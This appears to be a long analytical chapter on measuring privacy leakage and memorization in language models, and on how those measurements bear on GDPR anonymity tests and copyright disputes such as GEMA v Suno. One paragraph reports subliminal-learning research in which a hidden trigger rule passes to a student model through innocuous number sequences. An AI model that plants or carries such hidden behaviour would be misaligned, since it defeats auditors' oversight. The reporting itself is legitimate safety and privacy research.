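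Those figures are useful for ranking parts of a prompt, but they don't measure what an observer learns about a particular secret. A yes-or-no fact such as whether Marsh has diabetes holds at most one bit. The proof also covers only much smaller changes than replacing "diabetes" with "asthma" in her files.

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) divide a private dataset into 128 overlapping subsets, train a version of GPT-2 on each, and treat the choice of subset as the secret. The models vote on each token, and the system adds noise only where they disagree. The upper limit on leakage adds up token by token. At the strictest setting, a membership test could be right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the secret has only 128 possible values, they can also track an observer's beliefs about it,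 and they estimate the actual leakage at about 17% of the limit.

Their system could still output a memorized text. In one test, it produced a planted passage equally often whether or not the chosen subset's version had memorized it, so the passage revealed almost nothing about which subset was in use. If the passage were Marsh's letter, the measure would show practically no leakage, even though anyone reading the output could see her diagnosis.

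Two methods for systems of AI agents use simpler scores. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates mutual information with a neural network and averages it over the agents, so the score can hide one agent that leaks a lot when the others leak little. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) uses an observer's posterior belief in the true answer minus their prior belief. For users with diabetes, the fridge channel raises that belief from 10% to 52% on average, which describes their loss of privacy better than 0.055 bits does.

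Text can also carry information that its meaning does not show. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes unrelated text, and a "student" model trained on that text acquires the trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Much of the signal may lie in simple frequencies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often it began with each number, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights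 instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also usually faded when the student's instructions changed between training and testing. Dubiński and colleagues used adapters for all their students, so their results don't show whether the French rule would transfer without one. Still, an auditor who reads number sequences for their meaning would find no leak, even when another model can learn a hidden rule from them.

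### How many bits a model can hold

Bits can also measure what a model has stored. Morris and colleagues count a text as memorized to the extent that the model helps to compress it. A text with probability *P* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits to encode, so the memorized part is the saving compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge:

memorized bits = log<sub>2</sub> [larger of P<sub>model</sub> and P<sub>reference</sub>] − log<sub>2</sub> P<sub>reference</sub>

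If the reference model needs 120 bits to encode the clinic letter and the model under test needs 45, the model under test has memorized 75 bits of the letter. If the model under test needs more than 120 bits, its memorization is counted as zero.

Morris and colleagues measured the total capacity of small GPT-style models by training them on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. As they added strings, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters (weights) levelled off at about 25 million bits. The usual summary is 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 at the standard precision. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

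Morris and colleagues note that the figure is a lower limit, because training may not find the best way to store the data. Estimates also differ between settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied their method to a different task and family of models and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts.

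The zero floor in the formula can also hide learning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on random strings. The number of bits needed to encode unseen random strings fell from 1,068 to about 840, so the adapter had learned something about random text in general. But no training string took fewer than 704 bits to encode, and the measured memorization was zero. For ordinary text, the result also depends on the reference model, since a weak one makes general knowledge look like memorization.

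Morris and colleagues used capacity to predict how well a membership test based only on loss would work. They concluded that the test should do no better than chance on the average text for modern models, which train on at least 100 tokens per parameter. In checks on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, most predictions were close, but one score predicted to be 0.75 was 0.66. The prediction is also of little use for unusual texts or better tests, such as those that use a reference model.

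Capacity is similarly uninformative about any one document, because models don't memorize all their training data equally, as the results for *The Da Vinci Code* show. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits. Averaged over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to reveal a diagnosis. But it is also enough to hold 28.8 million letters of 1,000 bits each, possibly including Marsh's.

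## Choosing a test for personal data

A data-protection officer, who advises an organization on privacy law, needs to know whether a model holds or discloses information about particular people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and does not apply to anonymous data.

Suppose the developer that collected the clinic letter is based in Ireland. The GDPR then covers its use of the letter, even though Helen Marsh is American. If the trained model counts as anonymous, the developer can generally keep running it even if training on the letter was unlawful. If the model still holds personal data, the unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful too.

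### The two-part test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked it when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
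2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from a model. Which means are reasonably likely depends on who can access the model, what else they know, and how much time and money they would need. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher tests than one that only employees can use. A filter on outputs may make it less likely that someone obtains personal data by querying the model, but anyone with the weights can bypass it.

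Some models can be judged not anonymous without any test. The EDPB's examples are a model trained to mimic one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people in its training data.

For other models, regulators can ask for the results of tests such as extraction and membership inference. A good result is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. The EDPB also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters, although this average reveals little about any one document. A developer with poor records can breach its duty to demonstrate compliance even if nobody has extracted personal data from its model.

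### Does the model itself hold the data?

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that storing a language model does not involve personal data because the model contains none. It reasoned that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). Denmark's data-protection authority agreed.

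On this view, Marsh could ask a chatbot's operator to correct or delete what the system outputs about her, but she would have no rights over the model itself. The law firm MoFo (2024) adds that unlawful training would then not make it unlawful to use the model in a product.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues the opposing case, that a model that memorizes personal data may itself be personal data, even if the data was already public. The clinic's mistake in posting the letter would therefore not help the developer.

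Extraction results make Hamburg's position hard to defend as a rule for all models. One possibly memorized string that Ghosh and colleagues examined contained a programmer's name and email address. A model that reliably completes such a string connects a person to a fact, even without a separate entry for that person. Treating every model trained on personal data as personal data also goes too far, and the EDPB requires a case-by-case assessment. The law firm VISCHER similarly treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks how likely someone is to use that prompt in a given application.

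*LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the law should disregard the weights and apply when an output discloses information about an identifiable person. The argument rests mainly on American law, which generally penalizes disclosure or misuse. For example, the health-privacy law HIPAA covers clinics, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a developer that trains a general model on web text. On that reading, Marsh's clinic could be liable for posting the letter while the developer is not.

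ICLE is right that a harmful disclosure need not be an exact copy, but its evidence that memorization is rare is weaker. It divides the 604 confirmed extractions in the GPT-2 study by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues by more than 600,000 outputs to get about 0.1%. The researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so the true rate could be higher. An average also does not show whether any particular person is at risk. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, acting only after a disclosure may be too late, because the developer cannot recall every copy.

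### Comparing models with and without a person's data

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give a more precise way to decide whether a model reveals something about a person. The EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

The draft has three criteria for anonymous data: nobody can isolate a record that belongs to one person, link the data to other data about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference. The third is the most useful for language models, which rarely contain separate records. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data being tested, and could not have come from general knowledge. Data that fails a criterion is not necessarily personal, but it requires further analysis.

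If nobody can trace how a model reached an answer, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the model, one produced with the person's data and one without it. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison but usually removes only one record, while the EDPB's test removes everything relating to the person. For Marsh, that includes both the clinic's letter and her brother's letter mentioning her diabetes, so a model that learned the diagnosis from either would fail.

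General knowledge passes the same test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, then applies this to a new customer not in the data. The prediction concerns the new customer, but this does not show that the data on old loans also concerns that customer.

Retraining a large model without one patient's data is rarely practical, so an auditor usually has to use comparable patients as controls. This gives weaker evidence than retraining would, because no two patients are exactly alike.

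### Whose means of identification count

In EDPS v SRB, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on who must be able to identify a person before data counts as personal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names.

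According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not identify the people who wrote them. But the agency's duty to inform the commenters about recipients of their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

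The ruling makes little difference to a letter that names Marsh, but it would matter if the clinic replaced her name with a code, kept the key and sent the letter to an AI developer. The letter would remain personal data for the clinic, which would have to tell Marsh about the developer. It might be anonymous for the developer, but only if the developer could not identify her by means reasonably likely to be used.

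Publishing a model trained on the letter would increase the number of people to consider. The EDPB lists friends, colleagues, journalists and criminals among those who might identify someone. Marsh's colleagues might recognize her from her doctor's name and the age at which she became ill. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to look. It also says that a ban in a contract is weaker than a ban in law, so terms of service that forbid extraction are not enough.

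The GDPR may change. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. The changes are not yet law, and member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

### No number for "insignificant"

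Neither the Opinion nor the 2026 draft specifies how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. The EDPB, following the Court, asks whether identification would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break a law that people actually obey.

An officer can make this more concrete by converting a measured probability into the number of attempts an observer would need. If the probability for the clinic letter is 0.001, the observer would need about 3,000 attempts, which software can easily make. At a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, nobody could make enough attempts. The law sets no threshold between these cases, and the limit of 100,000 attempts that Cooper and colleagues used has no legal force. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, so a result that seems safe now may not stay safe.

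An observer also does not have to reach a set level of confidence. The EDPB says an answer must be close and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. An employer might reject an applicant over a 27% chance of diabetes, while a doctor would not prescribe insulin on the same evidence. Similarly, the EDPB recommends differential privacy without specifying a value of ε.

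A low average leakage rate does not show that everyone's data is safe, because an attack can succeed against just one person. If a model exposes one person in 100,000 and its training data covers 10 million people, it exposes about 100 of them.

### False statements and inferred traits

Extraction tests check a model's output for training text, so they miss false statements. If a chatbot falsely tells Marsh's employer that she has epilepsy, no training document will match, but the statement can still be personal data. The EDPB says that a model may yield "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data".

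ICLE objects that an invented claim is not evidence of memorization. A model that calls John Doe a lawyer in Chicago may just be combining a common name, a common profession and a large city. This is a good argument about what the model has stored, but the claim can still be harmful. ICLE accepts that false claims about real people may raise separate legal questions, such as defamation.

The officer should therefore test the output and the model separately. The EDPB gives the example of someone who concludes from "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green. The conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the statement remains anonymous. Similarly, a claim that Marsh has epilepsy is about her, whether or not the model holds any of her data. If a model trained without any text about her makes the claim just as often, the claim probably came from general patterns.

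The same applies to inferred traits. A chatbot that identifies a glucose monitor in Marsh's photographs produces personal data about her, although it may have learned nothing about her in training. An extraction test would miss this inference. The auditor has to supply the photographs, record what the model infers, and repeat the test without them.

In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB recommends that developers collect data from reliable sources, record its date and validate it before training. These steps could stop a model from repeating an outdated diagnosis, but they would do less to stop it from generating a false one.

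### Testing a claim that the model is anonymous

If the developer tells a regulator that its model is anonymous, the officer should try to disprove the claim for the people most at risk:

1. List everyone who could gain access to the model, including thieves and future customers. If the weights are public, test them directly.
2. Choose a random sample of letters, then add those that are unusual or appear many times in the training data.
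3. Measure the probability of exact and near copies, using long openings from the letters. Also try questions that an outsider could ask, such as "What illness does Helen Marsh have?"
4. Ask the same questions about comparable patients whose records were not in the training data.
5. Add a membership test if being in the data would itself reveal something, as with a diabetes register.

Suppose the officer asks each question 100 times, and the model answers "type 1 diabetes" 80 times for Marsh and at most five times for each of 1,000 comparable patients. That result would count heavily against the developer, because anyone who knows Marsh's name could learn her diagnosis, and the comparison with other patients makes a lucky guess unlikely.

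Suppose the model confidently says that all 1,000 of those patients have type 1 diabetes. At a prevalence of 0.6%, it would be right for about six of them, but nobody could tell which six. The EDPB's draft describes a similar case, in which an observer correctly infers one employee's salary without knowing whose, and treats the inference as too unreliable to violate the inference criterion. The roughly 994 false diagnoses would still be a problem for anyone who used the model in a product.

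### Investigating a patient's complaint

If Marsh complains that a chatbot revealed her diabetes, she should not have to prove that the model memorized the letter. The officer should ask the chatbot about her many times, in different words, first with web search and stored files switched on and then with both off. If the diagnosis appears only when they are on, the likely source is a web page or file. If it also appears with both off, the officer should ask about invented people with similar names to see whether the model is guessing.

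A repeated claim that Marsh has a particular illness counts against the company that runs the chatbot, whether the claim is true or false. Digital Policy Alert notes that even under Hamburg's approach, people can seek correction or deletion of a system's outputs. After the company makes a change, the officer should also test paraphrases, because a filter that blocks the word "diabetes" might still let through a statement that Marsh has injected insulin since her teens.

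If she wants the developer to remove her data from the model, she also needs evidence that the model holds it, so the comparison with and without her data becomes important. If she asks whether the developer trained on the letter, searching the training data is much more reliable than a membership test. A failed attempt to extract the letter does not answer either question.

### Testing an assistant with stored memories

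The data stored for Marsh's own assistant includes her name and diagnosis, so the officer doesn't need to ask whether it is anonymous. The officer has to find out whether the assistant reveals more than a task requires. The EDPB applies the GDPR's principle of data minimization to models in use as well as in training, so the personal data involved must be relevant and necessary for the purpose.

The InferPriv method fits this case. The officer has the assistant book a hotel, first with the clinic letter in its files and then without it, and compares how often a reader of the messages guesses diabetes. A clearly higher rate with the letter would count against the company if the booking did not require the information. Searching the messages for the word "diabetes" can miss leaks, because assistants in the InferPriv tests often revealed a condition without naming it.

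The law sets no acceptable rate here either, so the officer should choose one before seeing the results. The officer should also decide in advance which recipients need the information. Contextual integrity requires basing that decision on the norms of each setting, so that a message to Dr Amin about Marsh's treatment does not count as a leak.

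## Choosing a test for copyright

Copyright protects an author's original expression but not the ideas or facts it conveys. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures can be copyrighted but whose cooking methods cannot.

A copyright test can reach the opposite result from a privacy test. A paraphrase of the clinic letter harms Helen Marsh as much as a copy would, but it may not infringe anyone's copyright. The doctor or the clinic would normally own the copyright in the letter, so Marsh could not use copyright to protect her privacy.

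The observer's prior knowledge matters much less for copyright. Someone who owns a novel learns nothing new when a chatbot reproduces it, but the output may still infringe the author's copyright. A copyright auditor therefore has to measure how much protected expression the output contains.

### Substantial similarity

In the United States, someone who sues over a copy must prove that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. An author who independently writes something similar does not infringe.

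Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that federal appeals courts use different tests for similarity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary audience. In a music case, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, asked how much the defendant took of what pleases lay listeners. Neither test has a numerical threshold, so an auditor's limit of five token edits has no legal force. The limit is still a good way to find passages for a person to compare with the original.

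Counting shared events, as CopyBench does, suits novels better than news. A novelist invents the events, and a detailed sequence of them may be protected expression. The events in a news article are facts that anyone may repeat, so a lawful summary could get a high score.

A similarity test also cannot show that a copy is unlawful. The copier may have a licence or a defence such as fair use, which in the US depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

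### Copies in the weights

Developers copy works when they assemble training data, and a search of that data can show whether they copied a particular one. It is harder to tell whether the finished model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper explain that if the weights contain a copy of a novel, making the model counts as copying, and so does downloading the model to another server, even if nobody ever prompts it for the novel. Fair use might still excuse both. If the weights hold only information from which the model can assemble the novel in response to some prompts, the output may infringe but the model probably does not.

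The remedy could also depend on whether models contain copies. If judges decide that they do, plaintiffs could ask them to order the copies destroyed. Lemley, a law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI in such cases, told The Atlantic for *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was unsure whether models contain copies.

Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, brought by Germany's collecting society for musical works, the Munich court found that ChatGPT's model incorporated copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs. Pajović reports in *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich* that OpenAI said it would appeal. In Getty Images v Stability AI, London's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Both results could be right about the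 works in question, because a model can memorize one work and not another.

The Munich court went further in GEMA v Suno, decided on 31 July 2026. Suno's software turns text prompts into songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the ruling as directly contradicting London's on whether a model holds copies. Conventus Law details the evidence, which amounted to an extraction test on six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

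GEMA claimed only the music, and its prompts supplied only the lyrics, a style tag and the title. The court reasoned that lyrics affect where the stresses fall but can fit entirely different tunes, so if the output had the original melody, that melody must have come from the model. This is a sound way to separate what the model leaked from what the prompt supplied.

GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the matches. The court answered that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but repetition makes a coincidental match more likely. If a comparison wrongly matched one unrelated tune in 1,000, 176 attempts would have a 16% chance of producing at least one false match. A note-by-note comparison of a distinctive melody should have a much lower error rate. Coincidental matches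 for all six songs would also be very unlikely, unless GEMA had tried many other songs first. GEMA could have measured the false-match rate by running the same number of prompts with the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training.

Suno also argued that its model was too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim concerned six songs, and that models tend to retain works that occur often in the data. This reply is consistent with the research on capacity, which provides little evidence about any one document.

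The ruling, which Suno can appeal, holds Suno directly responsible because the songs appeared in response to open-ended prompts. Conventus Law infers that this reasoning would not apply to a provider whose infringing outputs appear only after prompts that push the model towards a particular result. An auditor who supplies half a page of a novel and asks for the next half can expect a dispute about whether that prompt is open-ended.

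Memorization may also affect whether training was lawful. EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out. The Munich court held that this exception covers the copies needed for analysis but not memorized copies in a model. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

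American judges have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data. When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, no US court had decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized. The US Copyright Office has said that anything in the weights is a fixed copy, though it cited no case. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a practical approach and find a copy only if the work is easy to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Courts would also have to decide how many attempts are too many, which would be difficult for a song that appears once in 176 attempts.

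### Copies in the outputs

The outcome of a copyright case can depend heavily on a model's outputs. In two Californian rulings from 2025, Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta, judges held that training on books was fair use, although the judge in Kadrey stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Neither case involved training material that reappeared in outputs. The judge in Bartz wrote that if users had seen infringing outputs, the authors "would have a different case". The Munich court relied on this difference between cases with and without infringing outputs when it applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use.

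Plaintiffs have to point to particular outputs. In 2024 a judge in Tremblay v OpenAI dismissed the claim that everything the model wrote infringed the authors' copyright. In 2025 another judge let The New York Times pursue its claim against Microsoft and OpenAI that outputs were substantially similar to its work.

The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its online articles to answer questions. The claim concerns a right that EU law gives to press publishers, which is separate from copyright but also protects expression and not facts. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, proposed how to decide the case in an opinion that does not bind the judges.

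In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar argues that a chatbot's use of an article can infringe if the chatbot got round a paywall or another technical barrier to reach it, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only reports the facts does not meet the second condition. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar also thinks paraphrasing alone does not make an answer lawful.

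The publisher's example seems to fail this test. Its article reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the environment. These invented details may mislead readers, but they are not copies, because neither was in the article.

An auditor could apply Szpunar's second criterion by asking a chatbot about a set of news articles and having readers compare the answers with the originals. Another outlet's report of the same event makes a good control, because it shares the facts but not the expression. If the answers resemble the control as closely as they resemble the original, the similarity probably comes from the facts. The auditor should use many articles, because Szpunar would generally find that a chatbot makes an article available to the public only if the article's expression is systematically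 recognizable in the chatbot's answers.

The judgment may not settle whether models contain copies. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He says training is generally lawful under the text and data mining exception, but he calls some of his views on these hypothetical questions provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases.

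### What measurements can show a court

Memorization researchers usually report an average extraction rate for a whole dataset, whereas a lawsuit concerns particular works. *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models* (Cooper) argues for measuring specific books instead. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models. The results varied too much between books and between models to support either side's general claims.

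Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B a short passage from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated the whole 304-page book with a 99.2% match. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. Memorization is the only reasonable explanation for a match that long.

The same procedure reproduced none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had also used for training. This does not rule out memorization. The output named the main character, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. A lawyer for Kadrey would therefore need to test for copied characters and events as well as wording, and check whether the model could have learned the names from reviews.

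The evidence needed also depends on whether the claim concerns the weights or the outputs. For a claim about the weights, the probability the model assigns to a passage is useful evidence, though a court following Lemley and Cooper's practical approach would also want to know how many attempts extraction takes. For a claim about outputs, the auditor should test the product people use, with its filters on, using ordinary requests. The safeguards that Cooper and Grimmelmann describe in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) can weaken a claim about outputs without affecting one about the weights.

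### Near access-freeness

Extraction tests look for copies after training. A developer may also want a guarantee that copies are unlikely, and in 2023 Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness for this purpose. For each protected work, the developer specifies a "safe" model trained without access to it. The real model is *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*:

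P<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × P<sub>safe</sub>(*y* | *x*)

The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs substantially similar to the work. Suppose *k* is 10 and the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing something substantially similar to a certain poem. The real model's chance is then at most 1,024 in a trillion, or about one in a billion.

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model from any training method:

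1. Split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half.
2. Train a model on each half.
3. For each possible output, take the lower of the two models' probabilities.
4. Scale these numbers up so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the first model has memorized a poem and outputs it half the time in response to some prompt. The second was not trained on the poem and gives it a probability of one in a trillion. If both models give all other outputs the same relative probabilities, taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output gives a total of about 0.5. Scaling these probabilities to total 1 doubles the poem's probability in the combined model to two in a trillion, so *k* is 1 for this prompt.

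### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen proved that this method can fail completely when the prompt contains only a work's ideas. Training software could also build an index that links a description of each work's ideas to its full text. For a poem, the description might be "rhyming advice for someone setting out in life", which copies nothing from the poem. The model would then output the full text when a prompt matches the description.

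The first model now gives the poem a probability of 100% and every other text a probability of zero. The second has no entry for the poem, so it gives the poem the same one-in-a-trillion probability as an ordinary model would. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each text leaves one in a trillion for the poem and zero for everything else. Scaling these up to total 100% gives the poem the full 100%, so the combined model outputs it every time.

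This is possible because the method lets *k* vary with the prompt. Here *k* is about 40, and 2<sup>40</sup> times one in a trillion is more than 1, so the limit rules out nothing. Cohen's second proof shows that even if a developer requires the same small *k* for every prompt, a user can still recover the training data by asking many questions.

Suppose *k* is 1 and the safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1 at random. The real model treats each prompt as a position in the training data and returns the binary digit stored there. This doubles that digit's probability from 50% to 100%, the most the requirement allows. A user who asks for each digit in turn can recover a 150-character poem, stored at eight digits per character, with 1,200 prompts. A smaller *k* only slows the user down. With *k* at 0.1, the model can give the correct digit about 53.6% of the time, so the user has to repeat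 each prompt many times and take the most common answer.

The proofs show what the definition permits, using systems that nobody would build by accident. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi found some practical evidence of weakness when they attacked an image generator protected by a related method. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, a single output had a 0.40% chance of infringing, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. With specially written prompts, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. Cohen considers this good evidence against the method but notes that the researchers changed the algorithm significantly, so the original guarantee does not apply to what they tested.

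### Tainted training and clean-room protection

Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed strategy lets a user copy from any dataset while knowing only the ideas of a work in it. The strategy must have a more than 99% chance of producing something substantially similar to a work in the data. Because the strategy must work for every dataset, its success cannot depend on the user knowing the wording. The indexed model is tainted because a user can copy a poem just by describing it. Cohen argues that near access-freeness cannot be an adequate definition of copyright protection because it allows tainted training.

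The alternative is modelled on the clean room used in reverse engineering. A company that wants a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the product must do but keeps the original from them. If the result resembles the original, the engineers did not copy it. Cohen applies the idea to a user of a generative model:

1. Choose a protected work and remove from the training data the work itself and everything that stems from it, such as copies and adaptations.
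2. Imagine that the developer trains a model on the remaining data and the same user works with it in the same way.
3. Call the user β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, the chance of producing something substantially similar to it is at most β. The same limit must cover protected works that the data never included.
4. Call the training method (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any protected work when using the real model.

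β therefore measures the user's own tendency to copy, and κ is the risk the user faces with the real model. A user who pastes in a novel and asks for a copy would get one even from a model that had never seen it, so the definition offers that user no protection. It does protect a careful children's author who owns a Dr. Seuss book and asks for an original story. Unlike near access-freeness, the definition covers everything the user does with the model, including asking many questions. Cohen proves that it excludes tainted training under mild assumptions.

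### What differential privacy guarantees

Researchers had often suggested that differential privacy should prevent copying, because it limits the effect of any one training record. Cohen proved a version of this for what he calls golden datasets, in which at most one item stems from any protected work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

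For a golden dataset that gives access to *N* protected works, training with (ε, δ)-differential privacy is (κ, β)-clean whenever:

κ ≥ (e<sup>ε</sup> × *N* + 1) × β + *N* × δ

The proof uses the fact that removing everything that stems from one work changes the dataset by at most one item. Differential privacy then ensures that the real chance of copying that work is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the clean-room chance, plus δ. The clean-room chance is at most β, so adding up the limits for all *N* works gives e<sup>ε</sup> × *N* × β + *N* × δ. A further β covers works that the data never included.

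If δ is negligible, the risk is about e<sup>ε</sup> × β × *N*. Suppose someone writing a wedding toast will tolerate a 10% risk of copying, and the model was trained with ε = 5 on data that gives access to 200,000 protected works. Since e<sup>5</sup> is about 148, the user needs:

β ≤ 0.1 / (148 × 200,000) ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>

That is about a 1 in 300 million chance of copying in the clean room. Cohen's paper gives about 10<sup>−6</sup> for this example, which is roughly the result without the factor e<sup>ε</sup>. The theorem requires that factor, so the correct figure is about 1 in 300 million.

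The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about 10<sup>−6</sup> or 10<sup>−9</sup>. At 10<sup>−9</sup>, the user in this example has a risk of about 3%, which is within the 10% limit. At 10<sup>−6</sup>, the formula gives a number far above 1, which guarantees nothing. The user would then be within the limit only if the data gave access to no more than about 670 protected works. A novelist who will accept only a one-in-a-billion risk would need a β of about 3 × 10<sup>−17</sup>.

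The allowance δ must also be much smaller than usual. A δ of one in 200,000 would alone add 1 to the risk and make the guarantee worthless, while a δ of 10<sup>−8</sup> would add only 0.002.

Cohen points out that adding up the risk over every work is very cautious, because a story about one subject is unlikely to resemble most of the works in the data. A limit that counted only works with related ideas could be much lower, but it would need further assumptions about which works can resemble each other.

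### Whether developers can meet the conditions

The theorem treats a whole work as one record and allows only one record to come from each work. It therefore does not apply to Google's VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers sequences of tokens and whose data mixture could repeat a document.

Cohen calls it hopeless to assemble a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch. Removing duplicates is not enough, because quotations, translations and fan fiction can all carry expression from the same novel. Buying licences is not enough either, because a licensed adaptation can still lead a model to reproduce the original, which the licence may not cover. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning an existing model is feasible but expensive. With 20,000 protected works and ε = 2, the user in the wedding example would need a β of about 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>,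 which is much easier to achieve. But the guarantee would not cover works that the existing model had already memorized.

The condition on the user is harder to verify. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, because people can copy something they have forgotten reading. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can keep β low enough, except that they write original work every day despite constant exposure to other people's.

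### Objections from copyright law

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. They say that definitions that limit a work's influence are too strict in some ways, because they restrict fair use and the use of facts, ideas and public-domain works. Such definitions are also too lenient in other ways, because a novel's expression may appear in reviews and pirated copies, so removing only the novel would leave that expression in the data.

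Cohen agrees with all of this. He says he aims to give conditions sufficient to prevent copying, not to replace copyright law with a formula. A developer gives up some lawful uses if the conditions are too strict, but the guarantee fails if they are too lenient. The golden-dataset requirement addresses the second problem by allowing a work's expression into the data only once. This is a good answer for a developer who wants to limit risk, but because the conditions are only sufficient, failing to meet the definition is not evidence of infringement.

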